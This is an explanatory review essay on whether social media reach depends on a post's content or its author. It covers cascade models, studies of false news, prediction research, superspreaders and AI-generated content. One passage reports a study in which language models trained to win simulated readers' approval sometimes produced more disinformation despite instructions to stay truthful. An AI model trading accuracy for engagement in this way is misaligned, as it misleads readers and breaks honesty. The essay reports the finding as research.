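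Tweets with links might not be typical, and a link can also spread by email or on Facebook, where the researchers couldn't see it. So they repeated the analysis on hashtags of five or more words, which people rarely use outside Twitter, and got similar results from 58,000 large cascades.

### What a simulation can reproduce

Goel and colleagues then asked what process would produce this pattern. They simulated messages spreading by the disease rule among 25 million people, running a billion cascades for each combination of settings. Each cascade started with a person chosen at random.

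| Shareability | Number of followers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all messages | Similar for everyone | Cascades are all of similar size, unlike real ones |
| Varies widely | Similar for everyone | A few cascades are huge, but the larger ones are much more viral |
| The same for all messages | From 10 to a million | Close to the data on size and on average virality |
| Varies widely | From 10 to a million | The larger cascades are again much more viral |

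The second version fails because nobody in it has a large audience, so a message can become popular only by passing through many generations. In the third version, *r*, the average number of further posts that each post sets off, was set at about 0.5. Roughly one message in a thousand then reached 100 people, average structural virality was about 5, and the correlation between structural virality and size was as low as in the real data.

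This is some of the best evidence that reach depends on who posts. Every message in the third version is equally shareable, yet a few become hits and most barely spread. The hits are the ones that start with, or happen to reach, somebody with a very large following. Popular posts on Twitter could in principle have spread the same way, without being any better than the rest.

But in the third version, simulated cascades of the same size varied much less in shape than real ones did. Letting shareability vary didn't help, because more shareable messages produced larger cascades rather than more viral ones of the same size.

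Goel and colleagues pointed out that a good fit also doesn't show that the assumptions are true, and they presumed that tweets differ greatly in appeal. Li, Cranmer and colleagues later estimated a separate infectivity for each message from the early stages of its spread (*Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, 2019). This improved predictions of which cascades would go viral. The improvement would be surprising if all messages were equally likely to spread, although an early burst of retweets can also reflect who has seen the message.

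### Does the poster decide?

For two reasons, even if most popular posts spread by broadcast, it does not follow that the person who posts them determines how far they go.

Someone other than the originator can broadcast a message. In the first two rows of the table of 101-person cascades, structural virality is 1.98 whether the originator or an amplifier has the large audience, because the measure doesn't depend on where the message started. Goldstein and colleagues found that even in the largest cascades, most people often got the message directly from "a few dominant individuals", who may or may not have been the first to post it.

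The relative importance of originators and amplifiers probably varies by subject. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* found that 91% of retweets came directly from the original tweet, so amplifiers played a small part. The AI-made picture of Maduro's arrest spread very differently, since its originator had 78 followers. When an amplifier shares a stranger's picture, who posts it clearly matters, but the amplifier also chose that picture over others, quite possibly because of what it shows.

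The second problem is that content can make a large difference to a broadcast without changing its shape. Suppose a celebrity posts two pictures and ten million followers see each of them. If 0.01% repost the first and 0.1% repost the second, one gets 1,000 reposts and the other 10,000. Both cascades have a structural virality of about 2, yet the second picture got ten times as many reposts from the same account. (Its reach may be only slightly greater, because ten million people saw each picture anyway.)

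Goel and colleagues' data are strong evidence that most popular posts benefited from at least one large audience. To find out how much of a post's success was due to its content, researchers would have to compare different posts from the same account.

### When small differences in content matter

The effect of content also depends on how close a message is to spreading by itself. When *r* is below one, the average cascade size is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), so the average of 1.3 that Goel and colleagues measured corresponds to an *r* of about 0.23.

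Now suppose that a change in the wording or the picture makes a message 16% more shareable, with everything else the same.

| *r* before | Average size before | Average size after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 3% |
| 0.23 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 5.00 | 13.89 | 178% |

The same 16% increase in persuasiveness makes the average cascade 5% larger when *r* is 0.23 and nearly three times as large when *r* is 0.8, which is closer to the critical point of one. Goel and colleagues cite estimates of 0.14 for links spreading between blogs and 0.99 for chain letters. The same increase would push a chain letter past the critical point, after which it could keep spreading until it ran out of new people.

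The formula can also include the size of the originator's audience. Each viewer has some chance of reposting the message, and each repost brings it to more viewers, so on average every viewer leads to *r* further viewers. The expected number of views is therefore

views = originator's audience × 1/(1 − *r*)

At an *r* of 0.23, a post that 200 people see directly gets about 260 views in total, and one that 200,000 people see directly gets about 260,000. Making the message 16% more shareable raises these totals to about 273 and 273,000. No plausible improvement in the content of an ordinary message could make up for that difference in direct audience. At an *r* of 0.8, the same 16% increase would raise the smaller post's total from 1,000 views to about 2,800, still far fewer than 200,000.

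These are averages, and the result for any single message from a small account depends heavily on whether an amplifier sees it. The value of 0.23 is also an average over hundreds of millions of items, almost none of which were reposted. The falsehoods that worry people are presumably not typical items, and some may have an *r* much closer to one. Even as an average, 0.23 may not be exact. The best-fitting simulation had an *r* of 0.5, which implies an average of at least 1.5 posts per cascade instead of 1.3, so the simulation seems to describe popular posts better than ordinary ones.

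The formula also assumes that *r* stays the same however far a message has travelled. Liang (2021) argues in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* that people's influence on each other weakens at greater depths, while similarity between connected users explains more of the sharing. Small improvements in content would then have much less effect. If *r* starts at 0.8 but falls by a tenth with each generation, a 16% improvement raises the average cascade from 3.2 posts to 4.2, an increase of about 31% instead of the 178% expected with a constant *r*.

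Despite these simplifications, branching models are a reasonable starting point even for very large cascades. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (Cheng, 2018) used them to model the structure of some of the largest cascades on Facebook.

### False news on Twitter

The best-known evidence that content affects spread comes from a study of rumors, *The spread of true and false news online* (2018). Vosoughi, Roy and Aral looked for tweets whose replies linked to one of six fact-checking sites, then traced the retweets of the claims. They found about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, of which 82,605 carried false claims, 24,409 true ones, and the rest partly true ones.

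False claims spread further than true ones. The largest false cascade involved 46,895 people and the largest true one 1,649. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Vosoughi and colleagues describe these people as "reached", but they counted only those who posted or retweeted a rumor, so presumably many more saw it. Still, only about 39% of false cascades got even one retweet, compared with 25% of true ones.

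People who spread false news had fewer followers than those who spread true news. They also followed fewer people, were less active, had newer accounts and were less likely to have Twitter's verification badge. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that false news spread further despite these differences.

These differences were all statistically significant but small. The largest gap between the two groups' distributions of follower counts was about ten percentage points, and for verification it was 0.4 points. The comparison also includes everyone who took part in a cascade, so an amplifier with millions of followers would be one person among thousands. And a cascade that grows large has to draw in many people with ordinary followings, so the wider spread could partly explain the lower follower counts. The comparison makes it unlikely that false news spread more widely because its typical spreader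 was better connected, but it doesn't rule out that a few large accounts caused the wider spread.

A second analysis comes closer to measuring shareability. Vosoughi and colleagues used 3.7 million occasions on which someone could have retweeted a rumor to estimate how the odds of a retweet depended on the claim and on the account that originally tweeted it. The odds were 1.71 times as high for a false claim as for a true or partly true one when the account's followers, age, activity and verification were held constant. The often repeated figure of 70% comes from this estimate.

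In the same analysis, the odds were 4.16 times as high if the original account was verified. So even in the study most often cited to show that falsehood spreads by itself, the poster's status made a bigger difference than whether the claim was false. Neither number cleanly measures cause and effect, since verified accounts may well post different kinds of claims.

Vosoughi and colleagues thought novelty might explain the appeal of falsehood. They compared rumors with a sample of the tweets users could have seen in the previous 60 days, and false rumors were less like those tweets than true rumors were. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust. But the researchers didn't claim that novelty causes people to retweet. Automated accounts don't seem to explain the results, which were much the same without them.

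Fact-checkers might pick falsehoods that are already spreading. To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a separate set of rumors that none of the six sites had investigated. False claims again spread further, although the cascades were much smaller. The largest reached 1,565 people for false claims and 128 for true ones.

By contrast, *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook, found little difference in depth between true and false rumors, and true ones got more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues replied that this sample was smaller and came mostly from before the rise of false news. Differences between the two platforms could also explain the conflicting results.

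### Comparing cascades of the same size

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false news also spread differently, more through person-to-person chains than by broadcast. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found the same on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. If false news has a characteristic pattern of spread, platforms might be able to recognize it without examining its content.

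But structural virality tends to rise with size when messages spread from person to person. If each post leads to two more, a cascade of seven people has a structural virality of 2.3 and one of 127 people has 8.4, although the people in both behave the same way. False cascades might therefore look more viral just because they are larger. The difference was also small, since the false cascades in the Twitter data were on average at most about 6% more structurally viral than the true ones.

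Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalyzed the same data but compared false cascades only with true cascades of the same size. Almost all the differences in structure disappeared, which suggests that false news spreads in much the same way as true news, but to more people. When they applied the same method to Goel and colleagues' data, the differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained, so petitions, for example, do seem to spread differently from videos.

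Johan Ugander, one of the two researchers, told Stanford News (2021) that if false stories spread through unusually long chains, platforms could warn users about stories that reached them that way. The reanalysis suggests that such warnings would appear about as often on true stories as on false ones that were shared equally widely. Juul and Ugander proposed that reducing the average "infectiousness" of false news might be enough to limit its spread.

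Under the branching formula, a modest difference in infectiousness could be enough to explain the data. In Vosoughi and colleagues' study, false cascades had about 43 participants on average and true ones about eight. If every cascade followed the simple formula, these averages would correspond to an *r* of 0.98 for false claims and 0.88 for true ones, a difference of 11%. The real values are probably lower, because some of these rumors started with large accounts and posts that attract a reply citing a fact-check tend to be popular already.

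The reanalysis also suggests that false news had an advantage because people were more likely to share it, rather than because a few large accounts spread it, at least for fact-checked rumors on Twitter before 2018. If large accounts had been responsible, we would expect false cascades to look more like broadcasts than true cascades of the same size, but they didn't.

Greater shareability can come from the audience as well as the message. A false story about a politician may spread well because it is well made or because it reaches people who already dislike the politician, and the cascade would have the same shape in both cases. Shareability can also change after a message is posted. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* studied the notes that users of X can add to misleading posts. Once a post received a note that users had rated helpful, its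 engagement fell substantially, although the post and the account behind it had not changed.

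## How much of a post's reach can be predicted from its content or its author

If the account behind a post determines how far it spreads, knowing the account should let us predict the spread, and knowing what the post says should hardly improve the prediction. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of millions of posts. Their results are among the best evidence that reach depends more on who posts than on what the post says, but they are easy to misread because something can have a large effect on reach and still be of little use for predicting it.

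### Share of variance explained

Researchers often measure how well a prediction works by R², the share of variance it explains. Suppose a small account and a large one each post the same two pictures and get these numbers of reposts.

| | Picture A | Picture B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small account | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Large account | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Average | 6 | 10 | 8 |

For someone who knows nothing about a post, the best guess is the overall average of 8. The errors are then 6, 4, 2 and 8, and their squares add up to 120. Someone who knows the account can guess 3 or 13, which reduces the sum to 20. The account therefore explains 100 of the 120, or 83% of the variance. Someone who knows only the picture can guess 6 or 10, which reduces the sum only to 104, so the picture explains 13%.

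But picture B got twice as many reposts as picture A from the small account, and 60% more from the large one. The picture explains little of the variance because the accounts differ much more than the pictures do. If the data included only the large account, the picture would explain all of the variance, even though the pictures and the audience were the same. R² therefore depends on which posts are in the data, and it doesn't measure the effect of improving or removing a post.

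People often confuse three claims about content. The first is that content doesn't predict reach, which means that certain measurements are a poor guide to how far certain posts will spread. The second is much stronger: content doesn't cause reach, so a post would have spread just as far if it had said something else. The third is that researchers may have measured content badly, in which case it could matter a great deal without improving their predictions. A researcher who recorded only that all four posts in the example were pictures would conclude that content explained nothing.

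### Predicting cascades on Twitter

In *Everyone's an Influencer*, Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) followed 74 million cascades of links that 1.6 million Twitter users started over two months in 2009. They used each user's record in the first month to predict the average size of their cascades in the second. The model sorted users into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicted the average for each group.

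The researchers gave the model each person's follower count, number of accounts followed, number of tweets, joining date and past success. Of these, the model used only the follower count and the number of reposts that the person's earlier links had received from direct followers. The most successful group had more than 1,870 followers and had averaged at least 6.2 such reposts. The model predicted about 8.7 further posts per link for this group, compared with 0.14 for the average link.

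The predictions explained almost all of the variation in group averages (R² = 0.98), but only about a third of the variation between individuals (R² = 0.34). Large cascades mostly came from people with many followers and a good track record, but these cascades were so rare that most such people didn't start one.

Bakshy and colleagues tested whether content would help predict cascade size by paying people to rate 1,000 of the links, chosen to include the 100 largest cascades. The raters recorded how interesting each page was, how positive it made them feel, what it was about and whether they would share it. Pages that were more interesting or made people feel more positive had larger cascades on average. But when the researchers added the ratings to their model, the ratings played no part in its predictions, and R² was 0.31. They suggested that people overrate content because they look for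 the qualities that successful posts share and forget how many failures had the same qualities.

This is evidence that content is hard to use for prediction, but not that it has no effect. Only 795 links remained after the researchers removed spam, dead pages and pages in other languages, a small sample for learning what makes a rare event happen. Strangers' ratings may also be a poor guide to what a particular account's followers like. Bakshy and colleagues warned that their results "do not imply causality".

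Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried again with more data and better models. They started from a simple equation:

success = *f*(skill) + luck

Skill here means everything stable about a post and its author that helps it spread, including the author's audience, and luck is whatever remains. R² is one minus the share of the variance left among posts with equal skill. It would be 1 if skill decided everything and 0 if luck did. Nobody can observe skill directly, so the researchers approximated it with facts about 852 million tweets that linked to 100 popular English-language sites in February 2015.

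| What the model knew before the tweet spread | R² |
|---|---|
| The content: site, subject, time of posting, spam score, topic and the link's past success | Well below 0.05 |
| The author's followers, accounts followed, number of tweets and joining date | Almost 0.2 |
| The author's average retweets on earlier posts as well | 0.42 for all tweets, up to 0.48 for those with complete data |
| All of these | Hardly any higher |

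The model predicted a post's reach almost as well from the success of the author's earlier posts alone as from all the features, including the post's content.

The measures of content were crude, however. The model put each tweet into one of 100 topics, so its data on two articles on the same topic from the same newspaper were nearly identical. Only the spam score reflected how the author had worded the tweet. The link's past success might have been a better measure of appeal, but Martin and colleagues calculated it from tweets up to the beginning of January, so a news story published in February had no score.

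They also estimated the best possible prediction by simulating eight billion cascades on a network of seven million accounts, where they knew every message's exact *r*, the average number of further posts per post. When all messages had the same *r*, between 0.2 and 0.3, knowing who started a cascade explained about 93% of the variance in cascade size. When *r* still averaged 0.2 but varied between messages with a standard deviation of 15% of that average, the share explained fell to 60%, even though the prediction now used each message's exact *r*. This is probably because more shareable messages produce larger and more erratic cascades.

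So in the simulation, differences in content make reach harder to predict, even for someone who measures them perfectly. Measurement error makes it harder still. At an *r* of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the estimate of *r* rose from 20% to 30%. Since researchers know much less about a real tweet's appeal, we should expect content to be a poor predictor of reach whether or not it affects reach.

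### Watching a cascade begin

Predictions improve a great deal once a post has started to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 photos posted on Facebook in June 2013 and reshared at least five times. After the fifth reshare, they used a model to predict whether each photo would reach ten reshares. About half did, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

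| What the model knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Speed of the first five reshares and of early views | 78.0% |
| Who the resharers were | 73.0% |
| How the resharers were connected, and the cascade's shape | 67.1% |
| Who posted the photo | 63.7% |
| The content of the photo and caption | 55.8% |
| Everything | 79.5% |

The original poster's characteristics predicted reach better than the content did, but the speed of the first reshares predicted it much better than either. That speed doesn't show whether the content or the poster made the difference, because a photo may spread quickly at first due to its appeal, the size of the poster's audience or luck. Martin and colleagues call prediction from early spread "peeking". It can help a platform catch a falsehood early, but it doesn't help anyone design a successful post.

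Content was again hard to measure. Software estimated whether each photo showed things such as food, a landmark or overlaid text, and counted emotional words in the caption. A model can't distinguish a dull poster from a fake picture of a president under arrest using only the information that each probably contains a person and some text.

Cheng and colleagues got around this problem by comparing copies of the same photo. They found 983 groups of identical pictures uploaded by different people, which set off 38,073 cascades in all. Success within a group was very unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.787 (0 means every copy does equally well, and close to 1 means a single copy gets nearly everything). When the researchers picked ten copies from each group, their model identified the most successful one about half the time, compared with one time in ten for guessing, mainly from how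 fast it spread early on.

This is strong evidence against a picture's appeal alone determining its reach. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a copy's success depends a good deal on where and when it appears in the network. Timing may have mattered because people were seeing several copies. Among photos with at least ten uploads, the most successful copy was twice as likely to be in the first fifth of uploads as in the last fifth. But comparing copies of one picture can't show how much better it did than other pictures would have done. Measuring that requires comparing different content from the same poster.

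### Same author, same link, different words

Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, noticed that people on Twitter often post the same link twice with different wording. CNN's national security account, for example, posted two tweets linking to the same story about Paula Broadwell. The tweet saying that she "looks to recapture 'normal life'" got five retweets, and the one saying that she had shared photos while fighting her "media portrayal" got 29.

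Tan, Lee and Pang collected 1.77 million such pairs, but the second tweet might do worse simply because followers had already seen the link. To check, they used another 632,000 pairs in which the wording was identical. The two tweets got about the same number of retweets when they were less than 12 hours apart and the author had more than 5,000 followers, so they kept only pairs that met these conditions. Twitter at the time showed tweets strictly in order of posting, so feed ranking couldn't favor one version over the other.

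They then dropped the half of the pairs with the most similar wording and, of the rest, kept the tenth with the biggest gaps in retweets. This left 11,404 pairs. They showed 100 of these pairs to 106 people, and the average person picked the more retweeted tweet 61.3% of the time. The majority choice was right for 73% of the pairs. A model trained on the other pairs was right 65.6% of the time on 1,770 new ones.

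More successful tweets tended to be longer and more informative, to resemble newspaper headlines, and to use words that were common on Twitter and in the author's earlier posts. Asking people to retweet also helped.

Wording therefore affects sharing even when the author, the audience and the story are the same. The model's 65.6% accuracy is a poor measure of how large the effect is, because the researchers chose pairs with unusually big gaps in retweets. Some of the model's errors must also be due to luck, since even identical tweets didn't always get the same number of retweets.

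Tan and colleagues also trained a second model the usual way, on unrelated tweets by many authors, and included follower counts and posting times. It was 98.8% accurate at telling the most retweeted tweets from the least retweeted, but only 55.9% accurate on the pairs. A model can therefore predict popularity very well while learning almost nothing about which wording works better.

Going from five retweets to 29 is a big improvement, but audiences differ in size by far more. In Bakshy and colleagues' data, the median account had 85 followers and the largest had almost four million. However, wording is only one part of content. Both of CNN's tweets were about the same true story, while someone inventing a falsehood can also choose the story.

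### Songs without authors

Chance also affects a post's reach, so whatever content leaves unexplained isn't necessarily due to the author. The Music Lab experiment measured how large the effect of chance can be. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people, mostly users of a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

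Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality, meaning its appeal to this audience when nobody knows what others chose. They randomly divided the remaining participants into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. If quality decided success, the same songs would get the most downloads in all eight worlds.

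Better songs did better on average. The best rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but almost any other result was possible. Success was also more unequal than among the people who chose independently. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs by popularity instead of at random, and success became more unequal and harder to predict from one world to another.

No song in this experiment had a famous sponsor, and participants couldn't recommend songs to each other. The differences between worlds came from small early accidents that later participants copied. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

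If fakes spread as songs did in the Music Lab, weak ones will seldom go far, and good ones may or may not. Twitter differs in an important way, because an account with two million followers can share a post, which couldn't happen to a song in the Music Lab. Still, the experiment suggests that luck may account for much of the half of the variance that Martin and colleagues couldn't explain. It isn't safe to attribute that half to hidden effects of content or authors.

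### Where do followers come from?

A more basic problem with comparing authors and content is that people often follow an account because they liked what it posted. Some of the reach that the studies attribute to the author is therefore due to the author's earlier content.

This problem is acute for the measure that predicts best, an author's past success, which Martin and colleagues calculated as the average number of retweets on the author's last 200 posts. Suppose two accounts have 10,000 followers each. One posts striking pictures, which 1% of its followers repost, and the other posts dull ones, which 0.1% repost. Their averages are 100 and 10, and these will predict the next post's reposts very well. Information about the next picture will add almost nothing, because each account nearly always posts the same kind of picture. In a statistical model, the whole difference will appear to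 come from the author, although the second account would get as many reposts as the first if it posted the same pictures.

So when content adds nothing to a prediction that already includes past success, it may only mean that authors are consistent. This objection applies less to the lower figure of almost 0.2, which is based on basic facts about the author without past success. It still applies in part because those facts include the number of followers, which good posts help to build.

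The objection doesn't reverse the result, though, because many large followings have little to do with the quality of earlier posts. The most-followed account in Martin and colleagues' data, with 76 million followers, belonged to the singer Katy Perry, who was famous for reasons other than her posts. Luck can also build an audience. Someone whose early posts happened to do well may gain followers who help later posts do well, much as early downloads led to more downloads for songs in the Music Lab. None of these studies measured how much of a typical following comes from good content rather than fame or luck.

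The objection matters more over longer periods. On the day someone posts a fake, the size of the account's audience is fixed, and it makes no difference how the account acquired it. But a propagandist who starts with no followers has to attract them over the course of a year, and one way to do that is to post things people want to share. Studies that predict the reach of single posts will miss this slower effect of content.

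### Can language models do better?

Most of the studies above predate modern language models, which can capture a text's tone and meaning instead of sorting it into one of 100 topics. If content predicted reach badly mainly because it was poorly measured, predictions based on these models should be much better.

The evidence so far is mixed. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines the titles people write when they share YouTube videos on Reddit, where readers follow subjects more than authors. It compares posts in the same community and accounts for timing and the videos' popularity. In the most demanding comparison, the more successful post shared the less popular video, so the video's popularity couldn't explain the post's success.

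BERT, a small and fairly old language model, picked the more successful title 74% of the time after training on such pairs. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, without this training, did only slightly better than chance. General knowledge of language therefore helped less than examples of what these communities had liked. But GPT-4o is far behind today's best models, so a current model might do better without special training.

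In a simulation where language models played all the users, a post's content predicted its reach better than its author did. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) measured how many comments each simulated user's posts received. Writing style alone predicted this with an R² of 0.19, and length alone with an R² of 0.18. Adding which model wrote the posts or which personality it had been given barely improved the prediction. With all these factors included, R² was still only about 0.26. This doesn't contradict the Twitter studies, because a model's name and personality are very different from having two million followers.

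Developers can also train language models to write posts that audiences like. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini each chose their favorite from each pair. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning posts and, in one version, also on the readers' stated reasons.

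With the version that used readers' reasons, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. El and Zou call this a 7.5% boost in engagement, but it is 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Readers in the simulation chose between two posts and did not share any. The proportion of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the model was instructed to stay truthful. In one case, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

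Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of the time, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, disinformation rose again for Qwen and fell slightly for Llama. So training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful, but the experiment doesn't show that falsehood makes posts popular. The only test on real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, used sales pitches.

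Meta has tested a similar method on real Facebook users. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used past advertisements that differed only in their text to train a model to write text that gets more clicks. For ten weeks in 2024, they gave about 35,000 advertisers either this model or one that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with the model trained on clicks got 6.7% more clicks per view.

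This is better evidence than a simulation because the readers were real and advertisers were randomly assigned a model. But the model was small even for its time, and the gain was over another AI model, not human writers. Clicking on an advertisement is also different from sharing a post. If the same training made posts 6.7% more shareable, the branching formula implies that the average cascade would grow by 2% at an *r* of 0.23, which is typical of links on Twitter, and by 37% at an *r* of 0.8.

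Most AI-written text is not optimized in this way, and it doesn't seem to have a general advantage. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) compared articles on the blogging site Medium by authors with similar numbers of followers. In every group, articles that a detector classified as AI-written got fewer likes and comments, though the gap was fairly small. Authors with 1,000 followers or fewer were the most likely to rely heavily on AI, so ignoring audience size would have exaggerated the gap. For misinformation on X, however, researchers have measured an advantage for AI-made content.

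## The few accounts that spread most false content, and what happens when they are removed

Researchers who study false content have found that a very small number of accounts, often called *superspreaders*, share most of it. An account can become a superspreader by posting very often or by having a large audience for each post. Frequent posting has little to do with network position, so the finding is weaker evidence than it first appears for the view that reach depends on who posts.

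Suppose one account has 1,000 followers and posts 100 false messages a day, while another has 100,000 followers and posts one. If every follower sees every post, both accounts get 100,000 views a day. The first account reaches 1,000 people, who each see 100 messages, while the second reaches 100,000 people, who each see one. If each account loses one message, the first loses 1% of that day's views, but the second loses all of them unless it posts something else.

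### How few people share most fake news

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to public voter records to study real voters. They counted as fake news any link to a website that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial standards of one. Their count therefore includes true articles on such sites and omits false ones in respectable newspapers. Between August and early December 2016, 0.1% of the accounts, or about 16 people, made 79.8% of the shares. The median account among these "supersharers" tweeted 71 times a day, compared with once every ten days for the median voter in the sample.

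Sixteen people are too few to say much about, so Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 664,391 voters. They found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites. The table, from the *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), compares this group with others. Occasional sharers are people who shared at least three links to fake news sites but were not among the 2,107.

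| Group | Median followers | Political links per day | Links to fake news sites per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters in the sample | 163 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Occasional sharers of fake news | 358 | 4.41 | 0.35 |
| Heaviest sharers of other political news | 720 | 5.01 | 0.13 |
| Supersharers | 1,148 | 15.86 | 2.76 |

Supersharers posted about eight times as many fake news links as occasional sharers and had about three times as many followers. Their audiences were larger than most people's, but they differed mainly in how much they posted.

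The supersharers also wrote very little of what they shared. Retweets made up 74.7% of the average supersharer's tweets, and original tweets only about 6%. Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many supersharers in 2016 were partly automated, but Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that at most 7.1% of the supersharers in their own sample were bots, and found nothing unusual in their posting times. Most likely, these people retweeted by hand all day. Someone who spreads falsehoods this way needs a steady supply of them, but doesn't need to use an AI model to write any.

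The 80% figures count shares, not views, so a link counts once whether the person sharing it has 50 followers or five million. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues also looked at audiences and found that 5.2% of the voters followed at least one supersharer. For the average follower, supersharers supplied 24.4% of the fake news available from the accounts that person followed. Both percentages are probably too low, because the sample covered only about 3% of adult American users and people could also follow supersharers outside it. Still, there is no reason to think that the people who made 80% of the shares also got 80% of the views.

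Supersharers got more reactions than other accounts. Among accounts that got any reaction from voters in the sample, the number of voters who replied to, quoted or retweeted a supersharer averaged 24.1% of the supersharer's followers in the sample, compared with 15.2% for the heaviest sharers of other political news. This doesn't show that supersharers' posts were more shareable, because someone who posts three times as many political links has more chances to get at least one reaction from each follower.

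### Picking out superspreaders in advance

A platform can stop a superspreader only if it identifies the account before most of the damage is done. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, tested how well early identification would have worked in 2020. They collected tweets that linked to any of 738 low-credibility sites from a 10% sample of public tweets. They ranked the 47,012 accounts that had originated such a tweet in January or February, then calculated how many retweets of low-credibility posts between March and October would have disappeared without the top-ranked accounts.

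One ranking used the number of retweets an account's low-credibility posts had already received. Another used the *h-index*, a measure borrowed from academic citations. An account has an h-index of three if at least three of its low-credibility posts got at least three retweets each, but fewer than four got at least four. If only one of those posts was retweeted, the account's h-index is one, however many retweets that post got.

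Removing the top ten accounts in either ranking would have eliminated over 34% of the retweets, close to the 38.1% that perfect foresight would have eliminated. But removing the ten accounts with the most followers would have eliminated almost nothing, presumably because they were famous accounts that seldom linked to such sites. An account with a large audience becomes a superspreader only if it keeps posting this kind of material. Among the superspreaders, those with more followers tended to get more retweets.

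These ten accounts differ in kind from the 2,107 supersharers. DeVerna and colleagues credited every retweet to the account that originally posted the tweet, so their superspreaders are originators, many of them political pundits and low-credibility news outlets. If a retired voter retweeted a pundit's false stories ten times a day, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues would count the voter as a supersharer, but DeVerna and colleagues would credit those retweets to the pundit. Because their method gives amplifiers no credit, the results can't show how much of an originator's reach came from being retweeted by a bigger account.

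Baribi-Bartov and colleagues similarly calculated that if Twitter had suspended the 1,639 people who were supersharers in August 2020, it would have removed 66.8% of the fake news links that voters in the sample shared over the next three months.

Both calculations assume that nobody replaces a removed account. But a banned user can open another account, and a follower who would have retweeted a false story from a pundit may find the same story elsewhere. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* raises the possibility that smaller accounts share enough misinformation to keep it spreading after the large ones are removed. The calculated reductions are therefore closer to upper limits than forecasts.

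Removing accounts also removes a lot of harmless material. Only 7% of the links shared by the median superspreader that DeVerna and colleagues picked by h-index went to low-credibility sites. Limiting how much people can post is less drastic. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, a cap of 20 political links per person per day reduced fake news content by 32% and affected only 1% of the content posted by people who weren't supersharers. But such limits can block supersharers' other content at a similar rate to their fake news. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues calculated that a limit of 50 retweets a day would block 42.4% of supersharers' fake news and 45.6% of everything else they shared.

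### Who posts AI-made images

The best evidence on whether AI content is similarly concentrated comes from the 2024 US election. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 24.7 million posts about the election from July to September 2024, which contained about 2.5 million images. They had GPT-4o classify each image as AI-generated or not, and it flagged about 12%. About 10% of the users who shared images accounted for 80% of the flagged images. A later version of the study, *Synthetic politics*, gives the same proportions.

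Chen and colleagues had first tested GPT-4o on 1,200 AI-made and 1,200 ordinary images, where it got an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged images that really are AI-made with the share of AI-made images that the model flags.) But its flags are less reliable when AI-made images are rare. A model that missed 4% of AI-made images and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary ones would score about 0.96 on a balanced test. If GPT-4o had those error rates on the election images, about 9% of the images would really be AI-made, and three in ten flagged images would be ordinary. The test images also came from general collections, not from election posts, whose images may be harder to classify.

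For text, Chen and colleagues trained their own smaller model, which flagged 1.4% of posts. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of human-written posts, most of the posts it flagged would be human-written.

Chen and colleagues point out that AI images seem much less concentrated than fake news, since 10% of users is far more than 0.1%, but these are percentages of different groups. The fake news figures are percentages of all the voters in the sample, the great majority of whom shared no fake news, while the 10% covers only people who shared images. It isn't clear whether that means all of them or just the 88,045 who shared an AI-made one. As a share of all 3.1 million users in the data, the 10% comes to about 1.2% on the first reading and 0.3% on the second, which is the same as the percentage of supersharers in 2020.

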